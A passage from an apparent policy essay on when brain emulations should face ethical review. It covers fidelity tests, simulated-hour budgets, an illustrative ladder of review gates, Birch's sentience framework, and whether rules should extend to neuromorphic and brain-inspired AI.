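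The loop is still a useful trigger because reviewers can easily verify it and teams usually have good reason to keep it. A team could cut the loop and play recorded sensations to the brain instead, but it could then no longer study how the animal reacts to the results of its own actions, which is usually why the team wanted a body.

### How well the model matches the original

Linssen and Koene, who work for the Carboncopies Foundation, a charity that promotes emulation, define fidelity as how well the emulation corresponds to the original. They propose testing both network activity and behaviour. The network tests compare measures such as how often neurons fire, how long they pause between spikes and how closely they fire together. The behavioural tests, which they describe for emulated people, cover skills such as memory, language and planning. Because the aim is to resemble the original,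 an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have difficulty reading.

There is no agreed set of tests for an emulation's fidelity, and Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set necessary but not sufficient to establish it. A single percentage can also mislead, as the published scores for the fly model show. Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of 164 tested predictions were correct, while Eon's launch announcement put the model's accuracy at 95%. The higher figure matches one part of the study, in which the team activated 106 types of neuron in living flies to see which ones made the fly extend its feeding tube. The model was right about 101 of them, or 95%. But only 14 types had any effect, so a program that always predicted no effect would have been right 87% of the time. On the remaining predictions, the model was right 84% of the time, which is still impressive for a model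 with such simple neurons.

The original may also be hard to define. Zanichelli and colleagues note that 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, so a model might match one worm and not another.

A close match between a model and an animal suggests that the model might share the animal's feelings, provided the two work in the same way, but often they don't. The survey describes networks trained on recordings from 284 worms that predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds without modelling the mechanisms that produce it. The digital sphinx walked convincingly even though its brain and body were modelled on different animals.

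A poor match is also a concern, because if an inaccurate model can feel anything, it may be worse off than an accurate one. A reviewer of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* observed that under some conditions the rat model fell into highly synchronised firing that could be called "epileptic-like". Linssen and Koene explain that updating a model too infrequently can by itself produce synchronisation. They also worry that low-quality emulations could have mental disorders not found in nature.

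A fidelity threshold would therefore exempt some of the models that most need attention, and a team could stay below it by not running the tests. Fidelity tests are more useful as evidence after something else has triggered a review. Eon says it is drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations. This might give reviewers a starting point, but a company that sells emulations shouldn't set the pass mark.

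### Why calendar days fail

Running time says little about whether a model can suffer, but it affects how much suffering there could be. To work out the total, multiply three numbers:

simulated hours = copies × speed × real hours

Speed here is the number of simulated seconds that pass in each real second. The full mouse cortex needed up to 32 seconds of computing for each second of simulated activity, so its speed was 1/32. Suppose a rule limited every project to 14 calendar days, or 336 hours:

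| Project | Copies | Speed | Real hours | Simulated hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 1 | 1/32 | 336 | 10.5 |
| One future mouse emulation in real time | 1 | 1 | 336 | 336 |
| A future service that rents out mouse emulations | 1,000 | 10 | 336 | 3,360,000 |

The rental service would simulate about 383 years of mouse life in the fortnight, and the Fugaku team less than half a day. The rental service would reach a limit of 336 simulated hours in about two minutes, while the Fugaku model could run continuously for 448 days before reaching it.

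The formula assumes that an emulation experiences simulated time at the normal rate, which follows if the same internal events produce the same experience. It also counts every copy separately. It is debatable whether a thousand identical copies receiving identical signals have a thousand experiences or one, but a cautious reviewer would count them all, and in practice copies would soon receive different signals.

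A team could evade a limit on simulated hours by opening a new project whenever the old one ran out. The limit should therefore apply to the total hours run from a saved brain file and all its copies, whoever runs them. Reviewers couldn't work out that total from the size of the computer. Zanichelli and colleagues first estimated that a mouse emulation would need around 0.1 petaflops (100 trillion calculations a second), but they now put it at 5 to 10 petaflops on the survey's website. The Fugaku supercomputer is capable of over 400 petaflops, yet it simulated about an eighth of a mouse brain's neurons far slower than real time because each neuron was modelled in so much detail.

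### A person's data

Laboratories can easily trace the origin of human data if they keep proper records of brain donors. This feature matters for a different reason than the others, because a model that contained one person's memories could expose their secrets even if it felt nothing. Linssen and Koene point out that anyone running an emulation could read its neural activity, and perhaps through that its memories and moods.

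A rule that applied to any human data would cover far too much research, since many brain models use measurements from human cells. A rule limited to a named person's brain would be easier to avoid, because a team could blend scans from several donors or build a human-sized model from statistics. The resulting model would not represent any one person but might still be able to suffer. Using one person's data should therefore add a requirement to the other triggers, not replace them.

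### An illustrative ladder

The following ladder is an illustration, not an existing rule or a published proposal, and its numbers are judgement calls. It covers models that take their wiring or cell data from real brains. It gives most weight to features that an outsider can check and that a team can't easily drop without giving up its intended experiment. Each gate also requires the evidence from the gates below it.

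| Gate | Trigger | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration | A tenth of an animal's neurons, or 100,000 neurons | One page listing the species, neuron count, level of detail, any body and expected simulated hours. The team doesn't wait for an answer. |
| 2. Short review | A million neurons; or 100,000 neurons with a body or learning; or half the neurons of an animal that research law protects | A list of known pain and reward circuits, tests of network activity, and a budget of simulated hours |
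| 3. Full review | A million neurons, plus a body, learning, a working pain pathway or access for outsiders | Independent checks of the tests, a rule for stopping abnormal runs, and reasons why a simpler model wouldn't do |
| 4. Mammal review | A quarter of a mammal's neurons | Tests of behaviour, an inspector with access to the logs, and a plan for the saved copies |
| 5. Human review | A million neurons modelled on one person's brain, or the sharing of a scan detailed enough to build such a model | The person's specific consent, a security plan, and someone independent to represent the emulation |

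A team that exceeded its budget of simulated hours would need new approval. The third trigger at Gate 2 is meant to cover the zebrafish larva, which would rank below the fly by neuron count alone.

| Model | Gates it would meet | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm | 1 | Covers all the neurons |
| Dynamic Worm | 1 | Covers 93% of the neurons; too small for Gate 2 |
| BAAIWorm | 1 | Covers 45% of the neurons; too small for Gate 2 |
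| Fly model, 2024 | 1 | 127,400 neurons, but no body or learning |
| Eon's fly, 2026 | 1 and 2 | More than 100,000 neurons with a body |
| Blue Brain, 2015 | None | 31,000 neurons, a tiny part of a rat's brain |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 1 and 2 | Nine million neurons, but none of the extra features at Gate 3 |

Eon's list of pain and reward circuits would be short, and its reviewers would probably approve the fly emulation within a day. The mouse cortex simulation would deserve a longer review. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex in a resting state, which makes pain seem unlikely, but the simulation's makers hope to use it to study how seizures spread. A reviewer might ask them to limit the simulated seizure time and to save enough data that nobody has to repeat a run.

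No model in the table meets Gate 3, but the mouse cortex model is close. Arkhipov told GeekWire that it lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. Adding plasticity would allow it to learn, and the team would then need a full review. The model would reach Gate 4 at about 17.5 million neurons, roughly twice its present size. The group's long-term goal is to model whole brains, eventually including human ones.

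A project could also skip the earlier gates. Arkhipov thinks a model of a macaque's whole brain, with six billion neurons, could already fit on Fugaku, though he stresses that a model that runs isn't necessarily complete or accurate. A monkey model with largely guessed wiring would go straight to Gate 4, even if it were only a test of the computer. Its makers would have to wait for a review that might find nothing to worry about. That delay seems acceptable for a project that needs one of the world's largest supercomputers, and reviewers could quickly approve a brief technical test by limiting it to a few simulated seconds.

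The review ladder is weakest for fly models. Someone could run a million copies of the 2024 fly model, without bodies, and only have to fill in a one-page form. If flies can suffer and simple simulated neurons are enough to reproduce that suffering, this could be worse than anything the higher gates are meant to prevent. Lowering Gate 2 to include every fly model would close the gap, but it would require a review for every student who downloads the connectome. A less burdensome fix would be to send any registered model to Gate 2 once its copies had run for a combined 10,000 simulated hours, which a million copies running in real time would reach in 36 seconds.

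## Fixed limits compared with tests for sentience

Most gates in the illustrative ladder depend on a number, such as a million neurons. A regulator could go further and forbid anything above that number, as the 14-day rule forbids growing embryos past 14 days. Or it could ignore size and assess whether each emulation is likely to feel anything. A fixed limit is easy to enforce but may have little to do with suffering. Testing for sentience would address suffering directly, but no existing test works reliably on software.

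### Why a fixed limit is attractive

Suppose the law forbade emulations with more than a million neurons. Two inspectors would agree on whether a laboratory had broken the law without needing a theory of consciousness. The laboratory would know whether its project was legal before it bought its computers, and a famous professor couldn't talk a committee into an exception. The public could also check whether scientists were keeping to the rule, since anyone who read that a laboratory had emulated two million neurons would know it had broken the law.

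People can accept a fixed limit even if they disagree about the reason for it. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, finds the Warnock committee's argument about twinning so weak that he doubts it persuaded even the committee. He suspects the members chose 14 days as a compromise and then looked for a principle to justify it. He counts this against the rule because the public had little part in the decision. But the compromise has lasted, and people who disagree about emulations may need a similar one.

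### Where a fixed limit goes wrong

A limit that has little to do with sentience will stop harmless work and let harmful work through. The human cerebellum almost certainly feels nothing, but *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (Birch, 2024) puts its neuron count at 69 billion, so a million-neuron limit would forbid emulating even a tiny piece of it. The same limit would permit any number of emulated fruit flies, although Birch considers it a realistic possibility that adult insects are sentient.

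The 14-day rule has the same fault if its purpose is to prevent suffering. Birch puts the earliest credible estimate for human sentience at about 12 weeks, so a limit based on sentience alone could be far later than even 28 days. He doesn't propose such a limit, because many people object to embryo research for other reasons, such as the sanctity of human life. Few people would object to emulating a mouse for reasons like these, so a limit on emulations that didn't track sentience would have little justification.

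Borrowing a limit from another case doesn't help much when that case is also uncertain. The bioethicists Koplin and Savulescu argued that organoids need no extra regulation until they resemble the brain of a 20-week fetus. Birch and Browning (2020), in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, replied that nobody knows when fetuses begin to feel, and that other researchers had suggested 12 weeks. Birch and Browning would rather look for signs of sentience in the organoids themselves.

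### Birch's framework

Since no test can prove that a system is sentient, Birch (2025) proposes in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* that reviewers instead decide whether it is "a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither". For a system to be a candidate, the evidence must show a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and must be sufficient to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. An investigation priority does not meet this standard, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and people are already doing things to it that might call for precautions.

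Birch counts all adult vertebrates and adult insects as sentience candidates, and roundworms as investigation priorities. He would also treat a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse as a candidate if it showed the same behaviors that made the animal a candidate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he calls emulating an animal's nervous system the most obvious route to sentient AI.

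Birch argues that it is reckless or negligent to put a candidate at risk of suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate. He wants experts to judge whether a system is a candidate, and a panel of about 150 randomly chosen citizens to judge the precautions. The panel would ask four things about each proposal:

- Is it compatible with human rights and shared moral values?
- Does it reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, failing that, by as much as any permissible option can?
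- Does it avoid costs beyond those reasonably necessary?
- Is it consistent with how society treats other risks?

A rule requiring teams to switch off an emulated mouse's pain pathways unless they are studying pain might well pass all four. A ban on all brain modelling would fail the third, because most brain models carry no realistic risk. Convening 150 people for every project would be absurd, but Birch suggests that small committees with some lay members could ask the same questions.

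Birch proposes a "brainstem rule" for organoids. An organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it develops, or grows connections into, a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. An artificial equivalent of a brainstem would also count. Some scientists think the top of the brainstem generates experience, while others think the brainstem only switches experience on. Both groups agree that a human whose brainstem has permanently stopped working feels nothing. For organoids that meet the rule, Birch suggests either a ban on creating that type of organoid or ethical review modelled on animal research.

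This is easier to apply than the earlier proposal by Birch and Browning, which would have brought an organoid under animal research law if it had an identifiable midbrain, thalamus or cortical subplate (an early layer beneath the developing cortex). Sleep-wake cycles show up in recordings, but people may disagree about whether a clump of cells is a thalamus.

If the brainstem rule applied to software, a complete emulation of a mouse would probably meet it. The 2025 model of a mouse's cortex wouldn't, because it has no brainstem. But if a programmer added a short routine that switched the cortex between sleep-like and waking activity, reviewers would have to decide whether the routine was an artificial brainstem. An emulated fly could fail the rule and still be a candidate for sentience, because Birch allows for other ways to qualify.

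### Consistency with the treatment of animals

Birch insists that rules for organoids be consistent with rules for animals. It would make little sense to forbid an experiment on an organoid that might be sentient if scientists then did it on a mouse that certainly is. The same applies to emulations. Suppose a team could answer a question by hurting 50 living mice once each or by running the same procedure 1,000 times on an emulated mouse. If a sentient emulation would suffer as much in each run as a living mouse, using the emulation does less expected harm as long as its chance of being sentient is below 5%.

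Consistency can also be used to argue for weaker protection of artificial candidates for sentience where living animals have little, as laboratory mice do under the US Animal Welfare Act. Birch sees this danger and wants the law to raise protection to an adequate level for both animals and artificial candidates.

Flies are a harder case because biologists can do almost anything to a living fruit fly without asking permission, which makes strict review of emulated flies look inconsistent. One answer is to discuss protection for living insects too, as Birch would. Another is that a programmer could copy an emulated fly a million times in an afternoon, which is faster than any laboratory could breed living ones. This would justify limits on the number of copies more easily than a review of every fly model.

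### Why theories of consciousness disagree about emulations

Birch sorts the serious scientific positions on sentience into five groups, according to which parts of a brain sentience requires under each. The table applies them to Eon Systems' embodied fly emulation, the mouse cortex model and a future emulation of a whole mouse. The verdicts are inferred from these positions and are not Birch's own. They also assume that software can be sentient.

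| What sentience requires | Eon's fly | Mouse cortex model | Whole mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mechanisms found only in primates | No | No | No |
| The neocortex, found only in mammals | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| The neocortex, or something that does the same job | Unclear | Possibly | Possibly |
| The midbrain, in vertebrates only | No | No | Possibly |
| The midbrain, or something that does the same job | Possibly | No | Possibly |

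Several well-known theories belong in the third row. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when it outcompetes other information for entry to a central workspace, which broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. If real mice have this process, an emulated mouse might well reproduce it. It is less clear whether a fly's brain does anything similar.

Integrated information theory is hard to place in the table. In its full form, it implies that any system whose parts are causally integrated has some experience, which according to Birch would include a kidney organoid. Under the theory, experience depends on the physical machine and not the program, so its supporters generally conclude that an ordinary computer running a perfect emulation would feel almost nothing. Birch considers the full theory too speculative to guide policy. Mandelbaum's argument that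 consciousness may depend on the way neurons convert signals would also lead to a "no" for all three models.

If a sentience test relied on one theory, its designers' choice of theory would therefore determine the result in advance. Birch and Browning avoid choosing a theory. They think precautions should follow if any serious and credible theory holds that an organoid's structures are sufficient for experience, even if the evidence for that theory is fairly weak. This standard is deliberately cautious, and a reviewer who applied it to the three models in the table would take precautions for all of them.

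McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, points out that researchers could find the conditions under which organoids become conscious only by creating conscious ones, which might then suffer. Emulation researchers who tried to check a test for sentience would have the same problem, and might cause the suffering the test is meant to prevent.

### When behaviour counts as evidence

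Reviewers could look at behaviour instead, but a designer can build a system to behave as if it were sentient. An animal that tends its wounds or avoids the place where it was hurt gives some evidence that it feels pain. Birch describes robot patients at Imperial College London that grimace when trainee doctors press too hard. Engineers programmed the grimace, so nobody thinks the robots are in pain. In Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), he calls this the "gaming problem" and applies it to AI systems that have learned to mimic people from trillions of words of text.

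Birch thinks the problem does not arise for neuron-by-neuron emulations, and that reviewers should take their behaviour at face value. That is reasonable when the behaviour follows from the copied wiring, as the 2024 fly model's response to sugar did. But few emulations will work from wiring alone, and Eon's fly relies on added software to walk. If a team adjusts a mouse emulation until it limps after an injury, the limp is weak evidence of pain because it mainly reflects the adjustment.

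Reviewers can reduce this problem by withholding some tests from the research team. They might test whether the emulated mouse gives up food for a virtual painkiller, provided that the team had never adjusted the model to do so. A positive result would be much stronger evidence than the limp, but a negative result would prove little, since the model might feel pain without being able to act on it. The test could also hurt the mouse, so reviewers should run it as few times as possible.

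### A rule for stopping

Reviewers will have to make decisions while these disputes continue. Let *p* be the probability that an emulation is sentient, *H* the harm of running it if it is, and *L* the loss from stopping it if it isn't. Running the emulation has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*. A reviewer who wants to keep the expected cost as low as possible should stop when

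*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

which is the same as

*p* > *L* ÷ (*H* + *L*)

If the harm is nine times the loss, the threshold is 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.1. The reviewer should stop any emulation with more than a one in ten chance of being sentient. The answer depends heavily on the ratio:

| Harm divided by loss | Stop if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

McKeown would accept the risk of making organoids suffer because he expects the research to lead to treatments for human disease. In this rule's terms, he thinks *L* is large compared with *H*, as in the top row. His argument is stronger for research that is close to producing a treatment than for a general-purpose mouse emulation whose medical uses are still vague.

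Copying has the opposite effect. If the ratio is nine for one copy, it is 99 for eleven copies, assuming the extra copies add no scientific value. With enough copies, the threshold falls almost to zero, and the rule would stop a project because of a possibility nobody has evidence for. Birch's framework prevents this because a system isn't a candidate for sentience, and needs no precautions, unless there is real evidence that it is sentient.

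The rule also shows when precautions are better than a ban. Suppose an emulation has a one-in-five chance of being sentient and the ratio is nine. The reviewer should stop the project in its planned form. But if shorter runs and virtual painkillers would cut the harm to a ninth, the threshold rises to 0.5 and the project can go ahead.

Birch would not want a regulator to apply this formula mechanically, and he describes his own proposal as "a procedure, not a decision rule". He rejects any single probability threshold as arbitrary, but the threshold here changes with the stakes of each project. His other objection, that nobody agrees on precise probabilities in these cases, is harder to answer. If one expert says 2% and another says 30%, the rule gives opposite answers at a ratio of nine. At a ratio of 99, both experts would stop the project, so they needn't settle their disagreement.

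Giving rough probabilities is also safer than describing them in words. British intelligence analysts use "realistic possibility" only for probabilities of 40% or more, a threshold Birch considers too high. A reviewer who applied it to the definition of a sentience candidate would ignore a one in five chance of suffering.

### When the limit makes mistakes

A fixed limit can't measure *p*, but it can sort projects into those more and less likely to involve sentience. Suppose teams propose 1,000 emulations, 100 of which would be sentient, and the regulator forbids any above a certain number of neurons. These figures are invented:

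| | Above the limit | Below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient | 80 | 20 |
| Not sentient | 270 | 630 |
| Chance that a project is sentient | 23% | 3% |

The limit stops 270 harmless projects and allows 20 harmful ones. If allowing a harmful project does nine times as much damage as stopping a harmless one, the total damage is 270 + (20 × 9), or 450. Allowing every project would bring the total to 900, as would stopping every project, so even a crude limit halves the damage.

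This result also depends on the ratio of harm to loss. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%, and even the projects above the limit fall short of it, so the regulator should allow everything. At a ratio of 99, the threshold is 1%, and the regulator should stop even the small projects. With these figures, the limit is the best of the three policies only when the harm is between about 3.4 and 31.5 times the loss. Below that range, having no rule would do less harm, and above it, a complete ban would, however clear the limit is.

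### Moving the limit

Critics say fixed limits last only until they obstruct research. Now that scientists can keep embryos alive up to the 14-day limit, Birch expects its opponents to seek a series of extensions, each too small to alarm the public, until the limit reaches a point the public would never have accepted in one step. Warnock herself worried about a slippery slope.

No legislature appears to have agreed to an extension yet, but emulation may be a harder test of fixed limits. Computers and brain maps are improving quickly, and a million-neuron limit would start to restrict research as soon as someone was ready to emulate a mouse brain.

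Defenders of fixed limits can reply that changing a limit in public is a strength. When a limit goes from one million neurons to two million, everyone can see the change and argue about it. A committee that judges each case separately can also become more lenient, and outsiders may not notice for years. Birch himself wants society to revisit its decisions regularly and whenever important new evidence appears.

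This reply is convincing if the people revising the limit have to give good reasons. While nobody can build a larger emulation, a limit sacrifices almost nothing, so *L* is close to zero. Once somebody can, *L* rises, which is a legitimate reason to review the limit. But the risk of suffering also becomes real at that point, so it may still be right to leave the limit unchanged. To guard against gradual loosening, each proposal should also state how far the new limit would be from the original. Five increases of 50% would raise a limit of one million neurons to about 7.6 million, though no single increase would look dramatic.

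### Combining a limit with an assessment

A regulator could combine the two approaches, using a numerical limit to decide which projects need review and an assessment of sentience to decide the outcome. Teams would know in advance whether they needed approval, and a harmless model of the cerebellum that exceeded the limit could still be approved.

Assessing projects above the limit is better than banning them all only if the assessment is accurate enough. In the invented example, suppose reviewers correctly clear 180 of the 270 harmless projects above the limit. At a ratio of nine, clearing one sentient project by mistake cancels the benefit of clearing nine harmless ones, so the assessment is worthwhile only if reviewers wrongly clear fewer than 20 of the 80 sentient projects. If they can't do that well, the regulator should keep the simple ban until they can. Attaching precautions to approvals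 would reduce the harm from mistakes.

The assessment should ask whether the emulation is a candidate for sentience, which credible theories support that, and what it might feel. The last question usually gets too little attention. Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, suggest assuming that organoids are conscious when treating them as non-conscious might harm them, so that researchers can ask what kinds of experience they could have. An emulation with a working pain pathway and one that only processes smells might be equally likely to be sentient but need quite different precautions.

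Birch proposes licences for companies whose work might create artificial sentience candidates, with a code of practice that fits this design. Companies would justify the work to an independent panel, disclose how many candidates they create, and immediately publish any behaviour that would suggest sentience in an animal. He also argues that regulation should run ahead of current technology, which for emulation would mean setting the numerical limit before anyone has successfully emulated a mouse brain.

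The main weakness of the combined design is that nobody assesses projects below the limit. In the example, 20 sentient emulations would go ahead without review. Reviewers could assess a random sample of these smaller projects each year and lower the limit if they kept finding models that might be sentient. They still couldn't be sure which models were sentient, but they would learn whether their quick check agreed with their careful assessment.

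Both the number and the assessment should be revised by a set date, perhaps every three years. A date alone may achieve nothing, as the Dutch ban on creating research embryos showed. But if the rules expired on that date, emulations would lose their protection, and if approvals stopped, researchers would be stuck, as American embryo researchers were after 1979. An independent panel could instead publish new rules by the date. These would take effect automatically unless the regulator rejected them with written reasons, and the old rules would stay in force until new ones replaced them.

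## Whether the gates should cover neuromorphic and brain-inspired AI

The illustrative ladder of gates covers only models whose wiring or cell data come from real brains. Many other systems, from low-power camera chips to the large language models behind chatbots, are partly inspired by the brain, and some of them might one day be able to suffer too. The most workable rule would cover models built from brain data, whatever chips they run on, and leave the most capable AI systems to a separate review.

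### How neuromorphic chips work

An ordinary computer moves data between its memory and its processor. A neuromorphic chip, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses, keeps each neuron's state next to the circuits that update it. Parts of the chip where no neurons are sending spikes use little power. In Loihi 2, a research chip made by Intel, neurons signal one another directly instead of through a shared memory.

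Designs differ in how much of the neuron they build into the hardware. BrainScaleS-2, a European research system, imitates neurons with analogue circuits, while Loihi 2 has specialised digital cores. SpiNNaker2 has 152 small general-purpose processors, and software determines how each neuron behaves. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) call the SpiNNaker design "completely agnostic to the algorithm" in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*. One SpiNNaker2 chip can simulate more than 150,000 spiking neurons and can also run ordinary deep learning, the method behind most current AI.

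### What a chip's neuron count measures

Makers and owners of neuromorphic computers usually describe their size in neurons:

| System | Stated capacity in neurons | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNcloud, TU Dresden | Up to 5 billion | Brain simulation and energy-efficient AI |
| Darwin Monkey, Zhejiang University | Over 2 billion | A DeepSeek language model; simulations of worm, zebrafish, mouse and macaque brains |
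| Hala Point, built by Intel for Sandia National Laboratories | 1.15 billion | Research on AI, including deep learning for video and speech |
| BrainScaleS-2, multi-chip version | 12,000 when fully equipped | Research on neural networks |

These figures describe how many neurons a machine could hold. Data Center Dynamics reports that Intel compared Hala Point with an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex, but nobody has emulated an owl's brain on it.

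The neuron counts are imprecise even as measures of capacity. The Dresden figure assumes 1,000 neurons on each of five million cores, according to eeNews Europe's *World's largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons*. Leipzig University has bought a SpiNNaker2 system for drug discovery with about 650,000 cores, which would hold about 650 million neurons at the same rate. Silicon Saxony's *SpiNNcloud Expands in Germany with Leipzig University AI and HPC System* (2025) gives the capacity of the manufacturer's server system as at least 10.5 billion neurons. That figure may refer to a larger version of the product. If it refers to Leipzig's system, each core would have to hold about 16,000 neurons.

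Neuromorphic chips also hold far less of a real brain than their advertised neuron counts suggest. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, put the 2024 fly model's 140,000 neurons on 12 chips. Each chip can hold a million neurons, according to *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026), so the fly's brain filled just over 1% of the stated capacity. The team ran out of memory for connections long before it ran out of neurons, because one neuron in the fly receives input from 10,356 others.

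The team saved memory by letting inputs of equal strength share a single entry, which cut the maximum number of entries per neuron to 165. This worked only because the model doesn't learn, so its connection strengths never change. A version that learned would probably need more chips for the same number of neurons.

*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes a roundworm simulation that also ran on Loihi 2, and *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) reports running language models on the chip. An inspector who knew only that a laboratory owned 12 of these chips couldn't tell whether it was simulating a fly, simulating a worm or running a language model. Zhejiang University reports simulating mouse and macaque brains but doesn't give the simulations' neuron counts or explain where their wiring came from, both of which a reviewer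 would need to know.

A review gate should therefore be based on the number of neurons in the model, not the capacity of the machine. Hardware speed matters more for a limit on simulated hours. Wang and colleagues found that Loihi 2 ran the fly model orders of magnitude faster than conventional hardware, so a team that switched to it could use up a year's allowance in days.

### From loose borrowing to fitted models

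"Brain-inspired" can describe almost any degree of resemblance to a brain. The artificial neurons in a large language model are simple mathematical units, and their connections come from training on text. A neuromorphic vision chip signals with spikes, as neurons in the brain do. Speck, for example, combines a sensor with a spiking processor and typically uses between 0.7 and 15 milliwatts on vision tasks.

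A connectome-constrained network, such as the fly model on Loihi 2, is much closer to biology. To build a digital twin of mouse cortex, by contrast, researchers record neurons in a living mouse, often while it watches videos, and train an artificial network to predict how the same neurons will respond to new videos. The twin is a simulation, not an emulation, however accurate it is.

### Three rules of scope

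A regulator could define the scope of the gates in at least three ways. A rule based on origin would cover anything copied from a nervous system. A rule based on architecture would cover anything organised like one. A rule based on capacities would cover systems that show certain abilities, such as learning to avoid harm or describing feelings. The verdicts below are inferences from these definitions, not rulings under existing law.

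| System | Origin | Architecture | Capacities shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic vision chip | Not covered | Covered if spiking circuits are enough | Not covered |
| Fly connectome network | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered, since it has no body and doesn't learn |
| Digital twin of mouse cortex | Covered only if recordings count as copying | Depends on the network's design | Probably not covered, since it only predicts activity |
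| Large language model | Not covered | Not covered, unless the rule looks for features such as a global workspace | Covered |

The origin rule is the easiest to check, because a laboratory can show where its data came from. It would not cover an AI system that came to suffer without any copying from a brain, even if training had organised the system like a mouse's brain. The rule would also need to specify whether recordings count. Including them would add little work, since most digital twins would either fall below the first gate or need only the one-page registration.

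An architecture rule based on hardware would be a mistake, because it would require a review of low-power cameras but not of the fly model when it ran on an ordinary computer. Wang and colleagues started from that ordinary-computer version and compared its firing rates with those of later versions to check that the model still behaved the same way. A better rule would be based on how a system processes information, but reviewers would then need to analyse each design in detail.

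Capacities are the most natural evidence for living animals, but they are less useful here. A mouse emulation without a body could be in pain and show no capacities, while a language model's descriptions of pain are subject to Birch's gaming problem. A rule based on capacities also takes effect late, since a system can show them only after somebody has run it.

### Metzinger's moratorium and the case for a broad rule

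The argument for a broad rule is that suffering matters equally wherever it comes from. *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) calls for a moratorium until 2050 on any research that "knowingly risks" synthetic phenomenology, his term for consciousness in artificial systems. Metzinger argues that nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. He considers it unethical to take such a large risk when nobody can calculate it, because there is no good theory of consciousness, or of suffering that applies across different kinds of hardware. He also wants funding for research on the problem, since the findings might justify lifting the ban early or extending it.

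Metzinger proposes four conditions that any system must meet to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself.
- States it would rather avoid become part of that self-model.
- It can't recognise the self-model as a model, so it experiences those states as real and its own.

Preventing any one of these would prevent suffering. None requires neurons or copying, so on this account an origin rule would exclude some systems for no good reason. Metzinger also expects commercial pressure to create suffering, because a system might learn faster if failure felt bad and it couldn't switch the feeling off.

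Work on consciousness indicators supports a broad rule too. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used neuroscientific theories to list 14 properties that would make an AI system more likely to be conscious. They found no existing system with more than a few of these properties, but thought developers could build most of them with the techniques of the time. Developers can also build them by accident, as with the Perceiver, an AI architecture that turned out to have some elements of a global workspace.

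The indicators could turn a vague architecture rule into a checklist, but they assume a version of functionalism. Metzinger's conditions are even harder to use because no one can yet confidently test software for any of them. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that his case for a ban rests on a category error.

The word "knowingly" in his proposal also creates a bad incentive. A company that studied whether its models might be conscious, and admitted it wasn't sure, would be knowingly taking a risk and would have to stop, while a competitor that never studied the question could carry on.

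### Why copying deserves its own rule

Under Sandberg's principle, the reviewer of a mouse emulation can start from the mouse, which almost everyone agrees can suffer, but a language model has no corresponding animal. Metzinger himself notes that suffering is so far known only in biological systems.

Some critics of AI consciousness go further and argue that biology is essential. Anil Seth thinks that consciousness may require life, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks it may depend on patterns of electrical activity that conventional computers can't readily reproduce. These views give little support to a narrow rule because they also count against consciousness in emulations, and Seth's argument would apply as strongly to an emulated mouse as to a chatbot.

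The practical argument for a narrow rule is stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical mouse emulation has a 10% chance of being sentient and a typical AI system has a 0.1% chance. On average, five out of 50 emulations would then be sentient, as would five out of 5,000 AI systems. A panel that reviewed all of these systems and gave each one equal attention would spend 99% of its time on AI, and probably too little on the emulations.

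However, this calculation counts each system once, even if a huge number of copies run at the same time, as they can with a popular chatbot. If such a chatbot could suffer, the harm might be far greater than anything in an emulation laboratory. That is a reason to carefully review the few most widely used AI models, but not every program with artificial neurons. Their reviewers would need to understand how those models learn, while emulation reviewers need to recognise a pain pathway in a connectome.

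The gates for emulation should therefore apply according to where a system's wiring comes from, and should cover commercial AI whose wiring is taken from a brain. Wang and colleagues hope that simulating connectomes will advance "neuro-inspired AI", so such products may well appear. A company that built a million neurons of mouse wiring into a robot would need the same review as a university doing the same work.

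### Butlin and Lappas's principles

For AI without any copied wiring, the closest published proposal to staged review comes from Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*. Conscium, a London organisation with which Lappas is affiliated, funded Butlin's work. They ask organisations to commit publicly to five principles:

1. Give priority to research that helps to prevent conscious AI from suffering and to understand its risks and benefits.
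2. Develop conscious AI only if this contributes significantly to those aims and there are effective safeguards against suffering.
3. Proceed gradually towards systems that are more likely to be conscious, with strict safety rules and advice from outside experts.
4. Share knowledge, but withhold details that would let irresponsible people build conscious systems.
5. Avoid overconfident claims about AI consciousness, including confident denials.

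The third principle most resembles a series of gates. Developers would assess a system before and during training, and before and after release, and independent experts would audit the process. An organisation that thought it had accidentally built a conscious system should generally pause its work and not deploy the system.

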